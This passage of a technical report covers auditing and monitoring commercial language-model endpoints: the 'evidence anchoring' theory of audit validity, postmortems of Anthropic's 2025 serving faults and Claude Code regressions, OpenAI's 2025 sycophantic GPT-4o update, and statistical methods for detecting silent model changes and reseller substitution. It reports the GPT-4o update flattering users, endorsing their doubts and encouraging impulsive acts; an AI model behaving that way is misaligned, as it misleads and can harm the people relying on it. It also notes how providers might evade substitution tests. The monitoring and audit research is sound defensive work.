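Facchini attributes the shared direction to the models having learned from similar data, in which investors had often rewarded elite education. The test may also have contributed. The prompt contains a name, a university and a few sentences about a product, with no revenue, work history or references, so the models had little except the university to tell the founders apart. A real fund would supply more information, which could make the premium smaller. The findings on origin are less secure than those on education because each group has only six names. ChatGPT generated the names, and nobody checked whether people or models associate them with the intended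 groups.

### Evidence anchoring

From these results Facchini builds a theory of "evidence anchoring", about how long an audit result can serve as evidence. It depends on two things. One is whether the property that the audit measured belongs to a single model or to a whole class of models. The other is who controls changes to the model, the organisation that has to answer for it or somebody else. The theory concentrates on the case in which the property belongs to the class and a provider controls the model, and makes four propositions about it:

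1. Class persistence: the property survives when the provider replaces one model with another.
2. Object-bound expiry: a result for one particular model goes out of date through version drift or product drift, even if the property itself survives.
3. Unobservable expiry: neither the organisation nor the regulator can tell from the result or from the model's responses when this happens, and no provider has to announce it.
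4. Misanchored accountability: the organisation therefore answers for a model outside its control, with evidence that may describe a different one.

Facchini wrote the theory in its present form after collecting the data from both Septembers, and acknowledges that those results can therefore be consistent with it but cannot confirm it. The test with six pitches is stronger evidence because Facchini fixed the expected direction of the premium on the day the October calls began, but it supports only the first proposition. Nobody has yet tested the cases in which a property belongs to one model or the organisation controls the model itself.

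The first proposition is also close to being true by definition. If a bias disappears with the next model, one can always say that it never belonged to the class. For the idea to be useful, an auditor must be able to tell beforehand which biases belong to the class, and the obvious way is to test models from several providers on the same day. If they all share a bias, the next model will probably have it too. The manufacturer might find that every model it tries makes more mistakes on handwritten invoices than on printed ones. It could then keep sending handwritten invoices to a clerk after an update, while treating its score of 480 out of 500 as out of date.

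How long an audit result stays valid also depends on how it is used. In September 2026, a fund that only wanted to know whether its tool favours elite universities would still have got the right answer from a year-old audit. But if the fund had used that audit to correct for the premium by adding a fixed sum to other founders' investments, the sum would have been wrong.

For the third proposition, Facchini relies mainly on an analysis of providers' documents, which found no contract that guarantees a stable model. The Claude result also supports the proposition, because the premium changed while the returned model name stayed the same. But "unobservable" is too strong, because Facchini observed the changes by repeating the test. Other methods can detect a changed endpoint with less effort, though the test result alone does not show whether the endpoint has changed.

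### A yearly deadline in practice

The yearly audits that New York law requires for hiring tools give limited evidence of how those tools change. Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing the Audits*, collected every audit under the law that they could find up to November 2024, 116 of them in 44 reports. Only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023 had a counterpart from 2024. Some of the 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the year before, and so to offer no new evidence. Some employers and auditors had overwritten the previous report by posting the new one at the same web address.

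Even with both reports, Gerchick and colleagues found it hard to interpret a change in the ratios, because the reports gave no version number or other sign of whether the tool had changed substantially. A different ratio might result from a new model, different applicants or a different choice of data. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that each audit identify the version of the tool and the period its data covers, and that employers keep old audits available.

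The buyer should keep a similar record of the underlying model, as Facchini also recommends, and save the exact prompt. Facchini could rule out a change in wording between the two Septembers only because the program had stored every prompt it sent.

Facchini also wants changes to the model, rather than a fixed interval, to trigger new audits. The triggers would include a retirement notice, a redirected name and a changed fingerprint. They would cover the switch to DeepSeek's successor, since a customer has to choose a new model when the old one is withdrawn. But gpt-4.1 would not have triggered an audit, because its name stayed the same and Facchini found no dated notice of a change in that year. Buyers therefore need scheduled audits as well, and Facchini's five-week results suggest that a year between audits is too long for a tool that makes important decisions about people.

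Local Law 144 would complicate prompt retesting because it requires audits to use historical data from real applicants wherever there is enough of it. The day after an update, the new version has no such data, and data from the past year may mix the results of two models without anyone noticing. The law allows test data when historical data are insufficient, and a test with invented applicants like Facchini's can produce results within hours. But the city has set no requirements for test data. Gerchick and colleagues found one audit whose applicant scores came from a random-number generator, and another in which every group had the same selection rate.

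Until recently, employers had little reason to worry about New York City's AI hiring law. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the New York State Comptroller concluded in December 2025 that the city's enforcement was "ineffective". The enforcing agency has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff, and WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) lists algorithmic decision-making among the commissioner's early priorities. Stricter enforcement would produce more audits on time, but unless those audits name the version tested, applicants and regulators still won't know whether they describe the tool in use.

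## Claude and GPT-4o in 2025: faults the providers' own checks missed

An audit of a specific model version can miss faults in how the provider serves that version. In August and September 2025, some of Anthropic's customers got worse answers from Claude models whose names had not changed. A few months earlier, OpenAI released a ChatGPT update that had passed its tests, then withdrew it within days. Both companies later explained in detail what had gone wrong.

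### Three faults in the servers behind Claude

Anthropic runs Claude on chips from Amazon, Nvidia and Google. Customers' software can call it through Anthropic's API (the interface programs use to reach the model), Amazon Bedrock or Google's Vertex AI. McAllister's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), written for Anthropic, describes three overlapping faults in this infrastructure.

| Fault | Models and dates | Share of requests | Fix |
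|---|---|---|---|
| Requests went to the wrong servers | Sonnet 4, from 5 August | 0.8% at first, 16% at the peak on 31 August | Corrected on 4 September, on all platforms by 18 September |
| Stray characters appeared in the output | Opus 4.1 and Opus 4, 25 to 28 August; Sonnet 4, 25 August to 2 September | Not published | Rolled back by 2 September |
| The software sometimes discarded the likeliest next word | Haiku 3.5, from 25 or 26 August; probably some Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 requests | Not published | Rolled back for Haiku 3.5 on 4 September and Opus 3 on 12 September |

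The first fault sent ordinary requests to servers that Anthropic had set up for much longer inputs. It affected few requests until 29 August, when a routine load-balancing change sent many more to those servers. About 30% of Claude Code users had at least one message go to the wrong servers. Some users were affected much more than others, because follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first. The share of misrouted requests also varied by host, peaking at 0.18% on Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Vertex AI.

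The second fault was a wrong setting on the servers that used Google's chips. It occasionally gave a high probability to text that should almost never appear, such as Thai or Chinese characters in an English answer.

The third fault affected how the software chooses Claude's next word. Claude calculates a probability for each possible word, and the software discards the unlikely ones before picking from the rest. In December 2024, Anthropic found that the software occasionally dropped the most likely word, and added a workaround. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been hiding a deeper bug in a shortcut for finding the most likely words, and the shortcut now sometimes returned completely wrong results. The bug's appearance depended on unrelated conditions, so the same prompt could work on one call and fail on the next.

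Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, it may correct a line of faulty code after seeing the error message, and a benchmark that scores only the finished program records a pass. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not submitted as feedback, which made the faults harder to reproduce. The complaints were confusing because each fault had different symptoms on different platforms. When complaints surged on 29 August, nobody at Anthropic immediately connected them with that day's load change.

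Anthropic responded by developing evaluations that better distinguish working systems from broken ones. It promised to run quality checks continuously on the servers customers use, and to build better tools for investigating users' reports.

### What customers heard, and when

Anthropic's notices to customers were honest but incomplete. IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025) preserves a status notice dated 29 August, in which Anthropic reported that Opus 4.1 had given worse answers from 25 to 28 August and that it had rolled back the cause. The dates match the second fault, which continued to affect Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

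Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), gives the dates of the routing fault in an entry of 9 September, five weeks after the fault began. In that entry, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that helped to isolate the bugs. It also described the routing fault as resolved on 4 September, but according to McAllister, Anthropic did not finish installing the fix on its own platform until 16 September. On 12 September, Anthropic added Opus 3 to its list of models affected by another fault.

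A regression attestation could have misled a buyer in the same way. If the invoice tool's vendor had used Sonnet 4 and rerun 2,000 sample invoices on 20 August, about 16 requests would have gone to the wrong servers, and some of those would still have returned correct results. The vendor could have truthfully attested that the score had barely changed. Eleven days later, up to 16% of requests were going to the wrong servers. If the contract required an attestation only for each new version, the vendor would not have owed one, because there was no new version.

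A duty to give notice could not have helped in early August either, because Anthropic did not yet know about the fault. Such a duty works only for changes a provider plans or faults it has found. For undiscovered faults, a buyer can only ask how the provider looks for them and how soon it will report what it finds.

### What the invoice test would have caught

Quarterly tests on 1 July and 1 October would have missed all three faults. A daily test would have had a modest chance of catching them. In early August, about four of the manufacturer's 500 test invoices would have gone to the wrong servers. Even if all four had come back wrong, the score would have fallen only from 480 to about 476, still above the minimum of 470.

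At the peak on 31 August, about 80 of the 500 invoices would have gone to the wrong server. The score would have fallen below 470 if this had turned more than one in eight of those 80 answers from right to wrong. Anthropic has not published how much worse the misrouted answers were, so we can't tell whether the test would have failed. If it had failed, the manufacturer would have known nine days before Anthropic published the dates. All of this assumes that the vendor called Anthropic directly. Through Bedrock, only about one invoice would have gone to the wrong server, even at the peak.

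The stray characters would have been much easier to catch. The accounts software can reject any reply that is not on the company's list of accounts. This check covers every live invoice and needs no answer key. It could have caught the fault on the first visibly corrupted reply, possibly on 25 August. Anthropic has since added a test for unexpected characters to its release process.

The third fault is the hardest for a buyer to catch. If the software drops the most likely word, the next most likely may be another real account, such as "building costs" instead of "repairs", which the list check would accept. A test with known answers might catch the error, but the tool might well get the invoice right when the manufacturer reran it. The manufacturer could then easily attribute the error to chance and close the exception. To avoid this, the manufacturer should rerun the whole test set several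 times and compare the average score with the baseline, even if every individual error disappears on a second try.

### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

The OpenAI case is different because OpenAI meant to change the model, and some of its testers had noticed that something was wrong. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then used in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic, or excessively agreeable. It flattered users, but it also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. According to OpenAI's first statement on the problem, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

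OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One of them rewarded the model during training for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check.

Before the launch, OpenAI ran automated evaluations of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. It also gave the update to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions on separate groups, and these users seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk for some time. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, pointed out to Fortune (2025) that the company's published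 rules for model behaviour already discouraged sycophancy.

Human testers did better than the automated tests. Some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model "felt" slightly off, though they were more concerned about tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI weighed their impressions against the favourable test results and decided to launch, which it later called "the wrong call".

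By Sunday OpenAI knew the model was misbehaving. Late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began a rollback to the previous version that took about 24 hours. Free users got the old version back first and paying users later on Tuesday, 29 April, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the metrics look good. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing and sometimes let volunteers try a model first. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and list their known limitations. It had not announced the GPT-4o update in advance because it expected the effect to be small.

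Outsiders can't easily judge whether OpenAI has kept its promise to block launches over behaviour. Hale (2026), in *OpenAI pulls new AI model release following widespread security worries*, reported that the company pulled a planned release in September 2026. But the reason was security, and OpenAI was already checking models for dangerous cyber abilities in 2025.

### Did the update reach business customers?

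OpenAI's account concerns GPT-4o "in ChatGPT" and does not mention the API. Commenting on that account, the programmer Simon Willison described ChatGPT's version as a "custom GPT-4o model" (Willison, 2025). The update therefore probably did not reach software that called a pinned version of GPT-4o through the API, but OpenAI did not explicitly rule this out. A company would have had more reason to worry if its software called an alias that followed ChatGPT's model or if its staff used ChatGPT directly.

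The test on 500 invoices would probably have shown nothing in either case, because the model has no user to flatter when software asks for an account number. If clerks also asked ChatGPT for advice, the company could have written 100 questions in which a clerk confidently proposes the wrong account ("This roof repair goes under office supplies, doesn't it?") and counted how often the model agreed. A sharp rise in that number after the update would have revealed the change in behaviour.

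The company would have needed such a test already running every day, because without an announcement it would have had no reason to schedule a special run for 25 April. A daily test might have raised an exception on that Friday or Saturday, a day or two before OpenAI acted. A weekly test on Monday would have run only as OpenAI was withdrawing the model, after a change to the system prompt had already softened the effect. Asking the clerks whether they liked the tool would have been misleading, because the users in OpenAI's own trial had liked it too.

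OpenAI could also have truthfully attested on 24 April that the update had passed the specified evaluations. A buyer would learn more if the attestation also had to include any objections from testers and the company's reasons for launching despite them.

### Did Anthropic's new checks work?

A second round of faults in spring 2026 tested Anthropic's promises. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published on 23 April 2026, traces a month of complaints to three changes in Claude Code, its programming tool. The changes also affected Cowork, another Anthropic product, and the Agent SDK, a kit other companies use to build software on Claude. They did not affect customers who called the API directly.

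On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning in Claude Code from high to medium, because long waits had made the program seem frozen to some users. In Anthropic's own tests, the medium setting had shown slightly lower intelligence on most tasks but much less delay. Anthropic accepted this trade-off and explained it in a message in the product. Most users kept the new default, but many complained, and Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

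The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. When a user returned to a session after more than an hour, Claude Code was supposed to delete its old reasoning once to save money, but it deleted the reasoning at every later turn. Claude kept working but gradually lost the record of why it had made its earlier choices. The code had passed several human and automated reviews, automated tests and use by Anthropic staff. Two unrelated experiments helped to hide the bug inside the company, and Anthropic took more than a week to find the cause. It fixed the bug on 10 April. Anthropic later found that its new model, Opus 4.7, could spot the bug in the code and Opus 4.6 could not. This is encouraging, although by then Anthropic knew which pieces of code to show Opus 4.7.

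On 16 April, Anthropic added an instruction to Claude's system prompt to keep its messages short. Weeks of internal testing had shown no regression. After users complained, Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations. One showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

The checks promised in 2025 did not prevent another long episode in which users found the problems first. But those checks mainly covered the servers that run the model, and Anthropic reports that it could immediately confirm the servers were working properly. The new faults were all in the software around the model. Anthropic has now promised to run broad evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, slow the release of changes that might reduce the model's intelligence, and have more staff use the same version as customers.

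A buyer with a fixed set of programming tasks would also have struggled to catch these faults. Tests that start a fresh session for each task, as most do, would not have triggered a bug that needed an hour's pause. The 3% drop was too small for most buyers to detect. If a tool normally completes 80% of its tasks and the rate falls to 77%, a simple comparison needs about 2,900 separate tasks per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall. Running the same tasks on both versions can reduce that number, but the faulty prompt was in use for only four days.

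Claude Code user Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 files recording her sessions, which contained 234,760 tool calls (actions such as opening or editing a file). LeadDev reported her finding that Claude had moved from reading files before changing them to editing first. It also reported that complaints went on for weeks before Anthropic gave an explanation. Anthropic's account does not confirm all her claims, but InfoQ (2026) judged that the symptoms she reported closely matched it.

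Her method needed no answer key and covered real work, including sessions left idle, but it needed records from before the trouble began. The manufacturer could keep the same kind of record by saving every account the tool proposes and every correction a clerk makes. If clerks corrected 4% of the proposals in July and 7% in the last week of August, the company would have reason to question its vendor, even if the provider's status page showed no fault.

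## Monitoring commercial model endpoints for unannounced changes

Users noticed the faults in Claude before Anthropic's own tests detected them, but only because they were getting worse answers. Researchers have developed a way to monitor an endpoint from outside without waiting for complaints. A monitor repeatedly sends the same short requests and tests statistically whether the replies have changed. With the right requests, this is cheap enough to do every hour.

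*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares two samples of replies, one from an endpoint and one from a trusted copy of the model. Each sample contains about ten replies to each of 25 prompts. The test counts how often two replies have the same text in the same position. If replies from one source match each other more often than they match replies from the other source, the endpoint is probably not serving the trusted model. In simulations with compressed or watermarked models, the test's median power, or chance of detecting a real difference, was 77.4%.

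In summer 2024, a test that compares an endpoint's replies with a trusted sample flagged 11 of 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had released. An auditor can also use an endpoint's own earlier replies as the trusted sample, to check for changes over time. Each audit cost less than a dollar, but the cost of continuous testing adds up. The DailyBench project ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

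### A one-letter prompt

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, cut the cost by using numbers that some endpoints return along with the text. A language model picks each token (a word or part of a word) according to probabilities, and some endpoints will return the logarithms of the highest five to 20 of them. The method works as follows:

1. The monitor sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output, together with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens.
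2. It repeats the request, for example ten times now and ten times later. One reply from each date is not enough because servers process several customers' requests together, and the mix slightly affects the numbers.
3. For each token, the monitor averages the log probabilities in each set and takes the absolute difference between the two averages. The mean of these differences is the distance between the sets. If a token is missing from a reply's list, the monitor fills in the lowest value on that list.
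4. The monitor pools all 20 replies, shuffles them into two random groups of ten and calculates the distance again. It does this many times. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a distance at least as large as the real one.

Suppose the test compares only two tokens. Their average log probabilities are −0.50 and −1.20 in the first set, and −0.62 and −1.00 in the second. The differences are 0.12 and 0.20, so the distance, which is their average, is 0.16. If only 10 of 1,000 shuffles produce a distance of at least 0.16, the p-value is 0.01, and the model has probably changed.

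To measure the method's accuracy, Chauvin and colleagues made 290 altered versions of five open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. They trained some versions a little further, deleted some of the weights in others, and added random noise to others.

| Method | Accuracy (AUC) | Yearly cost of hourly sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 multiple-choice algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
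| Model equality testing | 0.670 | $146 |

The AUC, or area under the curve, is the chance that a test on an altered model gives a larger distance than a test on an unaltered one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

The confidence intervals for the overall accuracy of log-probability tracking and the algebra questions overlap, so the difference in price is better established than the difference in accuracy. But log-probability tracking was much more sensitive to small changes, reliably detecting the removal of about one weight in a thousand, while model equality testing detected removal reliably only when half the weights were gone. All the methods did poorly at detecting LoRA, a light form of further training that changes the weights very little. The largest model in the benchmark had 8 billion parameters, so these figures may not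 apply exactly to the much larger models that companies usually buy.

### Prompts with two nearly tied answers

Most endpoints don't return log probabilities, so *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces B3IT, a method that needs only the text of the reply.

B3IT relies on a setting called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most likely token. For most prompts, one token is much more likely than the others, so a small change to the model doesn't change the reply. But for some prompts, two tokens are almost exactly tied, and rounding or server load can determine which one is picked. The model might answer "A" on one call and "B" on the next. Even a tiny change to the weights can break the tie, so that the model gives the same answer every time.

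Chauvin and colleagues proved that as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from almost any small change grows without limit relative to the noise if the top tokens are tied, but disappears if one token is more likely than the rest.

The monitor finds suitable prompts by sending many very short inputs three times each and keeping those whose replies differ. It collects 50 reference replies to each chosen prompt, and three new replies at every later check. In the simplest form of the test, the monitor reports a change if a reply appears in one set but not the other.

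With only three new replies, this simple rule often gives false alarms. If *k* tokens are exactly tied and the model has not changed, the chance of a false alarm is at most

k(1 − 1/k)^n₁ + k(1 − 1/k)^n₂

where n₁ is the number of reference replies and n₂ the number of new ones. For two tied tokens, this is 2 × (1/2)^50 + 2 × (1/2)^3. The first term is practically zero and the second is 0.25, the chance that three tosses of a coin all land the same way. One prompt would therefore give a false alarm in about 25% of checks. Using five prompts and reacting to any mismatch would make matters worse, because at least one of them would give a false alarm 76% of the time.

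Chauvin and colleagues instead measured how far the share of each answer had changed and averaged this distance over five prompts. If a prompt's two answers were originally equally likely, three identical replies give a distance of 0.5, and a two-to-one split gives about 0.17. If the model has not changed, the average reaches 0.5 only when the three replies are identical for each prompt, which happens in about one check in 1,000.

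In their field trial, they also required the average to stay below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four more. This makes a chance alarm very unlikely but delays real ones. A monitor with this rule would confirm a change as brief as OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update only around the time the provider withdrew it.

On a benchmark of altered models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 with hourly checks that cost $2.20 a year. The best earlier text-only method cost $67 a year and reached 0.88.

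### An hourly test and its 438 false alarms

A monitor that tests an endpoint every hour at the 5% level will raise about 438 false alarms a year (8,760 hours × 0.05) even if the model never changes. When neighbouring tests share most of their data, the alarms tend to come in bursts, but the expected number is the same. A vendor that watched ten endpoints this way would get about twelve false alarms a day.

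The simplest way to limit false alarms from repeated testing is to set a stricter threshold. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) tests for changes in features of a model's writing, such as vocabulary and sentiment. Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm, just as testing many times does, so the paper uses the Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. For a year of hourly tests, this lowers the threshold from 0.05 to about 0.0000057 and keeps the chance of even one false alarm in the year to at most 5%.

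An exact permutation test can't meet such a threshold with small samples. There are 184,756 ways to split 20 replies into two groups of ten, and swapping the two groups doesn't change the distance between them. The smallest possible p-value is therefore 2/184,756, or about 0.000011, which is nearly twice the threshold. With ten replies on each side, the monitor would never raise an alarm, however much the model had changed.

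For their field study of log probabilities, Chauvin and colleagues used more replies and a different rule. They compared 24 hourly replies with the next 24 and reported a change only if the distance was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average and greater than 1.0. A distance of 1.0 means the probabilities of the listed tokens had typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. This rule prevents alarms about small fluctuations but misses many of the subtle changes the method detected in the laboratory. The AUC of 0.915 therefore does not describe the accuracy of the field results.

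Control charts can pick up smaller changes by adding up evidence over time. Chauvin and colleagues suggest trying one called CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". Suppose the distance is normally about 0.10. Every hour, the monitor subtracts 0.15 from the latest distance and adds the result to a running total, which it never lets fall below zero. It raises an alarm when the total reaches 0.50. A single reading of 0.40 adds 0.25 to the total, which falls back to zero over the next five normal hours. But if the distance rises to 0.25 and stays there, the total grows by 0.10 an hour and triggers the alarm after five hours. A lower alarm threshold would catch the change sooner but give more false alarms.

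Sequential tests limit the chance of a false alarm over the whole monitoring period, however often the auditor checks the results. For example, an auditor might use a prompt that the model answers with A half the time and B half the time, and want to detect a change that makes it answer A 90% of the time. The score starts at 1. Each A multiplies it by 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, and each B multiplies it by 0.1/0.5, or 0.2. The auditor raises an alarm if the score reaches 20, which would happen if the first six answers were all A. If the model hasn't changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is at most one in 20.

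A test with this guarantee has less power. In an example from *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025), an ordinary test of 100 observations detects a difference 91% of the time, and a sequential test detects it 79% of the time. The comparison favours the sequential test because that test uses the true size of the difference.

The score can also shrink so much during months without a change that a new change takes a long time to push it back up. CUSUM avoids this because its total can't fall below zero, but it gives up the lifelong guarantee and will eventually produce a false alarm. CUSUM is probably the better choice for a vendor that can check an alarm by rerunning a few hundred test invoices.

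### Suspected changes at commercial endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues queried 189 endpoints at ten providers every hour over more than four months in 2025. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 of the endpoints, a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models. Each host decides how to run these models, so an endpoint can change even though the original weights are public.

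None of OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed a change. At the average rate, they would have had about six changes between them, so this is some evidence that OpenAI's service was steadier than most. The result does not rule out smaller shifts, such as the one Facchini measured in gpt-4.1 over a year. The host also seems to matter, because the monitor flagged a change to GPT-4o on Microsoft's Azure.

In June and July 2025, Chauvin and colleagues asked several providers about earlier suspected changes. xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply. Lambda and Nebius AI said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. No provider confirmed a particular change.

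In the B3IT trial in early 2026, Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight persistent changes. One was clearly confirmed because it matched an entry in the public changelog of the provider Together AI. On 29 January, Together had redirected requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters, so this was plainly product drift. Two other changes, at Hyperbolic and Atlas Cloud, involved a DeepSeek model for which Together had also redirected requests that month, so those hosts may have made the same swap. The other five have no public explanation.

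Together, the two field studies found 45 suspected changes, and a provider's record directly supports one of them. The rest may still be real, since providers seldom publish such changes, but nobody can calculate how often the monitors were right.

A correct alarm does not identify the cause, because new weights, a different chip or a rewritten system prompt can all shift the same measurements. The size of the shift also does not show how much the change matters. At one endpoint run by the provider Chutes, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software splits text. The manufacturer would have no reason to worry about that, but a much smaller shift in the log probabilities could accompany new mistakes on foreign invoices.

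The monitors can also miss changes. Both check only the start of a reply, so they might not detect a provider shortening long answers at busy times. They are also likely to miss faults that affect only a few requests. When Anthropic's routing fault affected 0.8% of requests, a monitor making 24 calls a day would have had about a 17% chance of reaching a wrong server at least once that day.

Many endpoints don't return the log probabilities that this tracking requires. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many providers, only 164 of the 710 endpoints that responded (23%) returned them. Providers can also make tracking more expensive. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own service. At the same prices, hourly tracking would still cost only about $1.70 a year, up from $0.14.

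B3IT works on more endpoints, including some for Claude models. In a separate survey, Chauvin and colleagues found at least one nearly tied prompt at 78% of 131 endpoints. The method failed at two Amazon endpoints because they did not return the model's reasoning, which includes the first token.

The manufacturer can't run either method through its invoice tool, because the tool only accepts invoices and returns account numbers. If the vendor names the endpoint, the manufacturer could open its own account with the provider and monitor the endpoint directly. However, this would miss any change to the vendor's prompt, and the provider might send the manufacturer's requests to different servers from the vendor's. The vendor is better placed to run the monitor, which would cost a few dollars a year. Chauvin and colleagues recommend such a monitor as a cheap first check that triggers a fuller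 investigation. An alarm would be a reason to rerun the 500 test invoices that day instead of waiting for the end of the quarter.

### A cheaper model under another's name

A reseller might also charge a company for an expensive model but send some or all of its requests to a cheaper one. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, cite a study of unofficial resellers in which about 45.8% of endpoints failed an identity check. One endpoint sold as GPT-5 looked like GLM-4-9B, a much smaller model.

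An auditor detects substitution by comparing the endpoint with the genuine model, rather than with the endpoint's own earlier behavior. An honest reseller's endpoint can also differ from the official service, because the reseller may use another temperature, add its own system prompt or run the model on different hardware. The auditor has to allow for these differences and still detect a substitute.

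In *KBF*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare a reseller's endpoint with the official one using questions about obscure numerical facts. They first ask the official endpoint each question several times and keep the questions that always get the same answer. They keep consistent wrong answers too, because other models are unlikely to make the same mistakes. They then ask the official endpoint the remaining questions once more to measure how often its answers change. If the reseller's answers differ from the original ones significantly more often, the test flags the reseller's endpoint.

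IRIS, a method from Zhang and colleagues, prompts a model for random numbers. Language models are bad at generating these, and each has its own biases, such as favouring certain digits. IRIS learns the patterns of the genuine model and of likely substitutes. It can then estimate what share of requests went to a substitute and often identify the substitute. It needs more queries when that share is smaller, about eight at 40% and about 64 at 5%.

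In *API-TAIL*, Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026) run the genuine model themselves and calculate how likely it is to produce each of the endpoint's replies. A legitimate change of settings tends to shift the likelihood of the whole batch, whereas partial substitution adds individual replies that stand out as unlikely. They therefore fit one temperature to the batch, which removes most of the common shift, and count the replies that still stand out. They set the alarm limit by running the genuine model under 16 to 19 legitimate configurations.

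| Method | What the auditor needs | Substitutions caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| KBF, by Fang and colleagues | The official endpoint | All 155 full substitutions tested | None in 16 tests, and none in 28 later ones |
| IRIS, by Zhang and colleagues | Replies from the genuine model and likely substitutes | 85% on average when 30% of requests went elsewhere | 1.7% |
| API-TAIL, by Mei and colleagues | The genuine model's weights | At least 69% in 13 of 16 settings when 10% of requests went elsewhere | At most 6.9% at each of 26 honest endpoints |

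These figures come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Of 272 model pairs, the IRIS result excludes 54 that were too hard to tell apart, many of them closely related models. KBF had no false alarms in 44 tests, which is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 7%.

When Fang and colleagues ran IRIS, it wrongly flagged 4 of 16 genuine endpoints. That is far above the rate its developers reported, though Fang and colleagues were testing a rival to their own method. In their tests, model equality testing also wrongly flagged 29 of 30 genuine endpoints with altered prompts and temperatures. Mei and colleagues adjusted model equality testing to tolerate honest differences, but it then never caught a 10% substitution in their main comparison. A test that reacts to every difference is useful for noticing that something changed at one endpoint, but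 it is a poor basis for accusing a reseller.

Zhang and colleagues' own results support this caution. When the researchers compared providers hosting the same open-weight model, they could tell the providers apart in 14 of 15 pairs. They attribute the differences to compressed weights and the software that runs the model, not to substitution.

In the field, KBF flagged 7 of 28 endpoints on six reseller platforms, and six of the seven were for Claude models. Fang and colleagues also tested seven platforms that sold Claude Opus 4.6 at both a low and a high price. KBF flagged the cheaper version on five of them and the more expensive version on one. This pattern would be expected if some resellers were substituting models to cut costs, but Fang and colleagues say that finding the cause would take further evidence. An audit costs so little (about $0.67 for GPT-6 Astra, once the questions are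 ready) that a buyer with a suspicious result can easily repeat it before complaining.

Substitutions between closely related models are the hardest to detect. API-TAIL almost never detected when 10% of long replies came from one hosted copy of Qwen3.6-27B instead of the newer Qwen3.8-27B. Even when the share rose to 25%, it detected the substitution at most 7% of the time. Outsiders also can't use it to check Claude or GPT models, because it requires the weights, which they don't have.

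A dishonest provider could try to recognise the test questions and send only those to the genuine model. Zhang and colleagues also cite research in which a weaker model learned to imitate the fingerprint of a stronger one. KBF generates new questions that look like ordinary requests, which makes them harder to recognise, but a provider that identified them all could still evade detection.

Stronger checks need the provider's help. *DiFR* (2025) uses a shared random seed, the number that determines the random part of a model's choices. An auditor who has the seed and the weights can reproduce a reply almost exactly, which makes a substituted model much harder to hide. *Auditor-Assisted Summary-Channel Verification for Hosted LLM Identity Substitution* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) proposes that an auditor prepare a secret statistical mark for each model. The provider would add it to the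 short summary of the model's reasoning that accompanies an answer, and the auditor could then check the mark without access to the provider's servers. But the mark verifies only the summary, so the answer could still come from another model if the provider produces the two separately.

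## What model providers promise about notice, and what they gave

Monitoring an endpoint can reveal a change only after it happens. The provider knows about most changes beforehand and could warn its customers. Before relying on such warnings, a buyer needs to know which changes the provider has promised to announce, how far ahead, and whether it has kept those promises.

Facchini searched the public documentation and terms of use of the five providers in the bias study for promises about notice. The search also covered Together AI, which hosted the DeepSeek models used in the study. Facchini accessed the pages on 29 October 2026 and sorted 43 passages from them by subject, such as notice periods, the meaning of model names and the right to change the service.

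| Company | Stated minimum notice | Notice given | What the contract provides |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months; 3 for specialised variants; about 2 weeks for previews | gpt-4.1: 3 months | OpenAI may update its services; the customer may leave if they lose material functionality |
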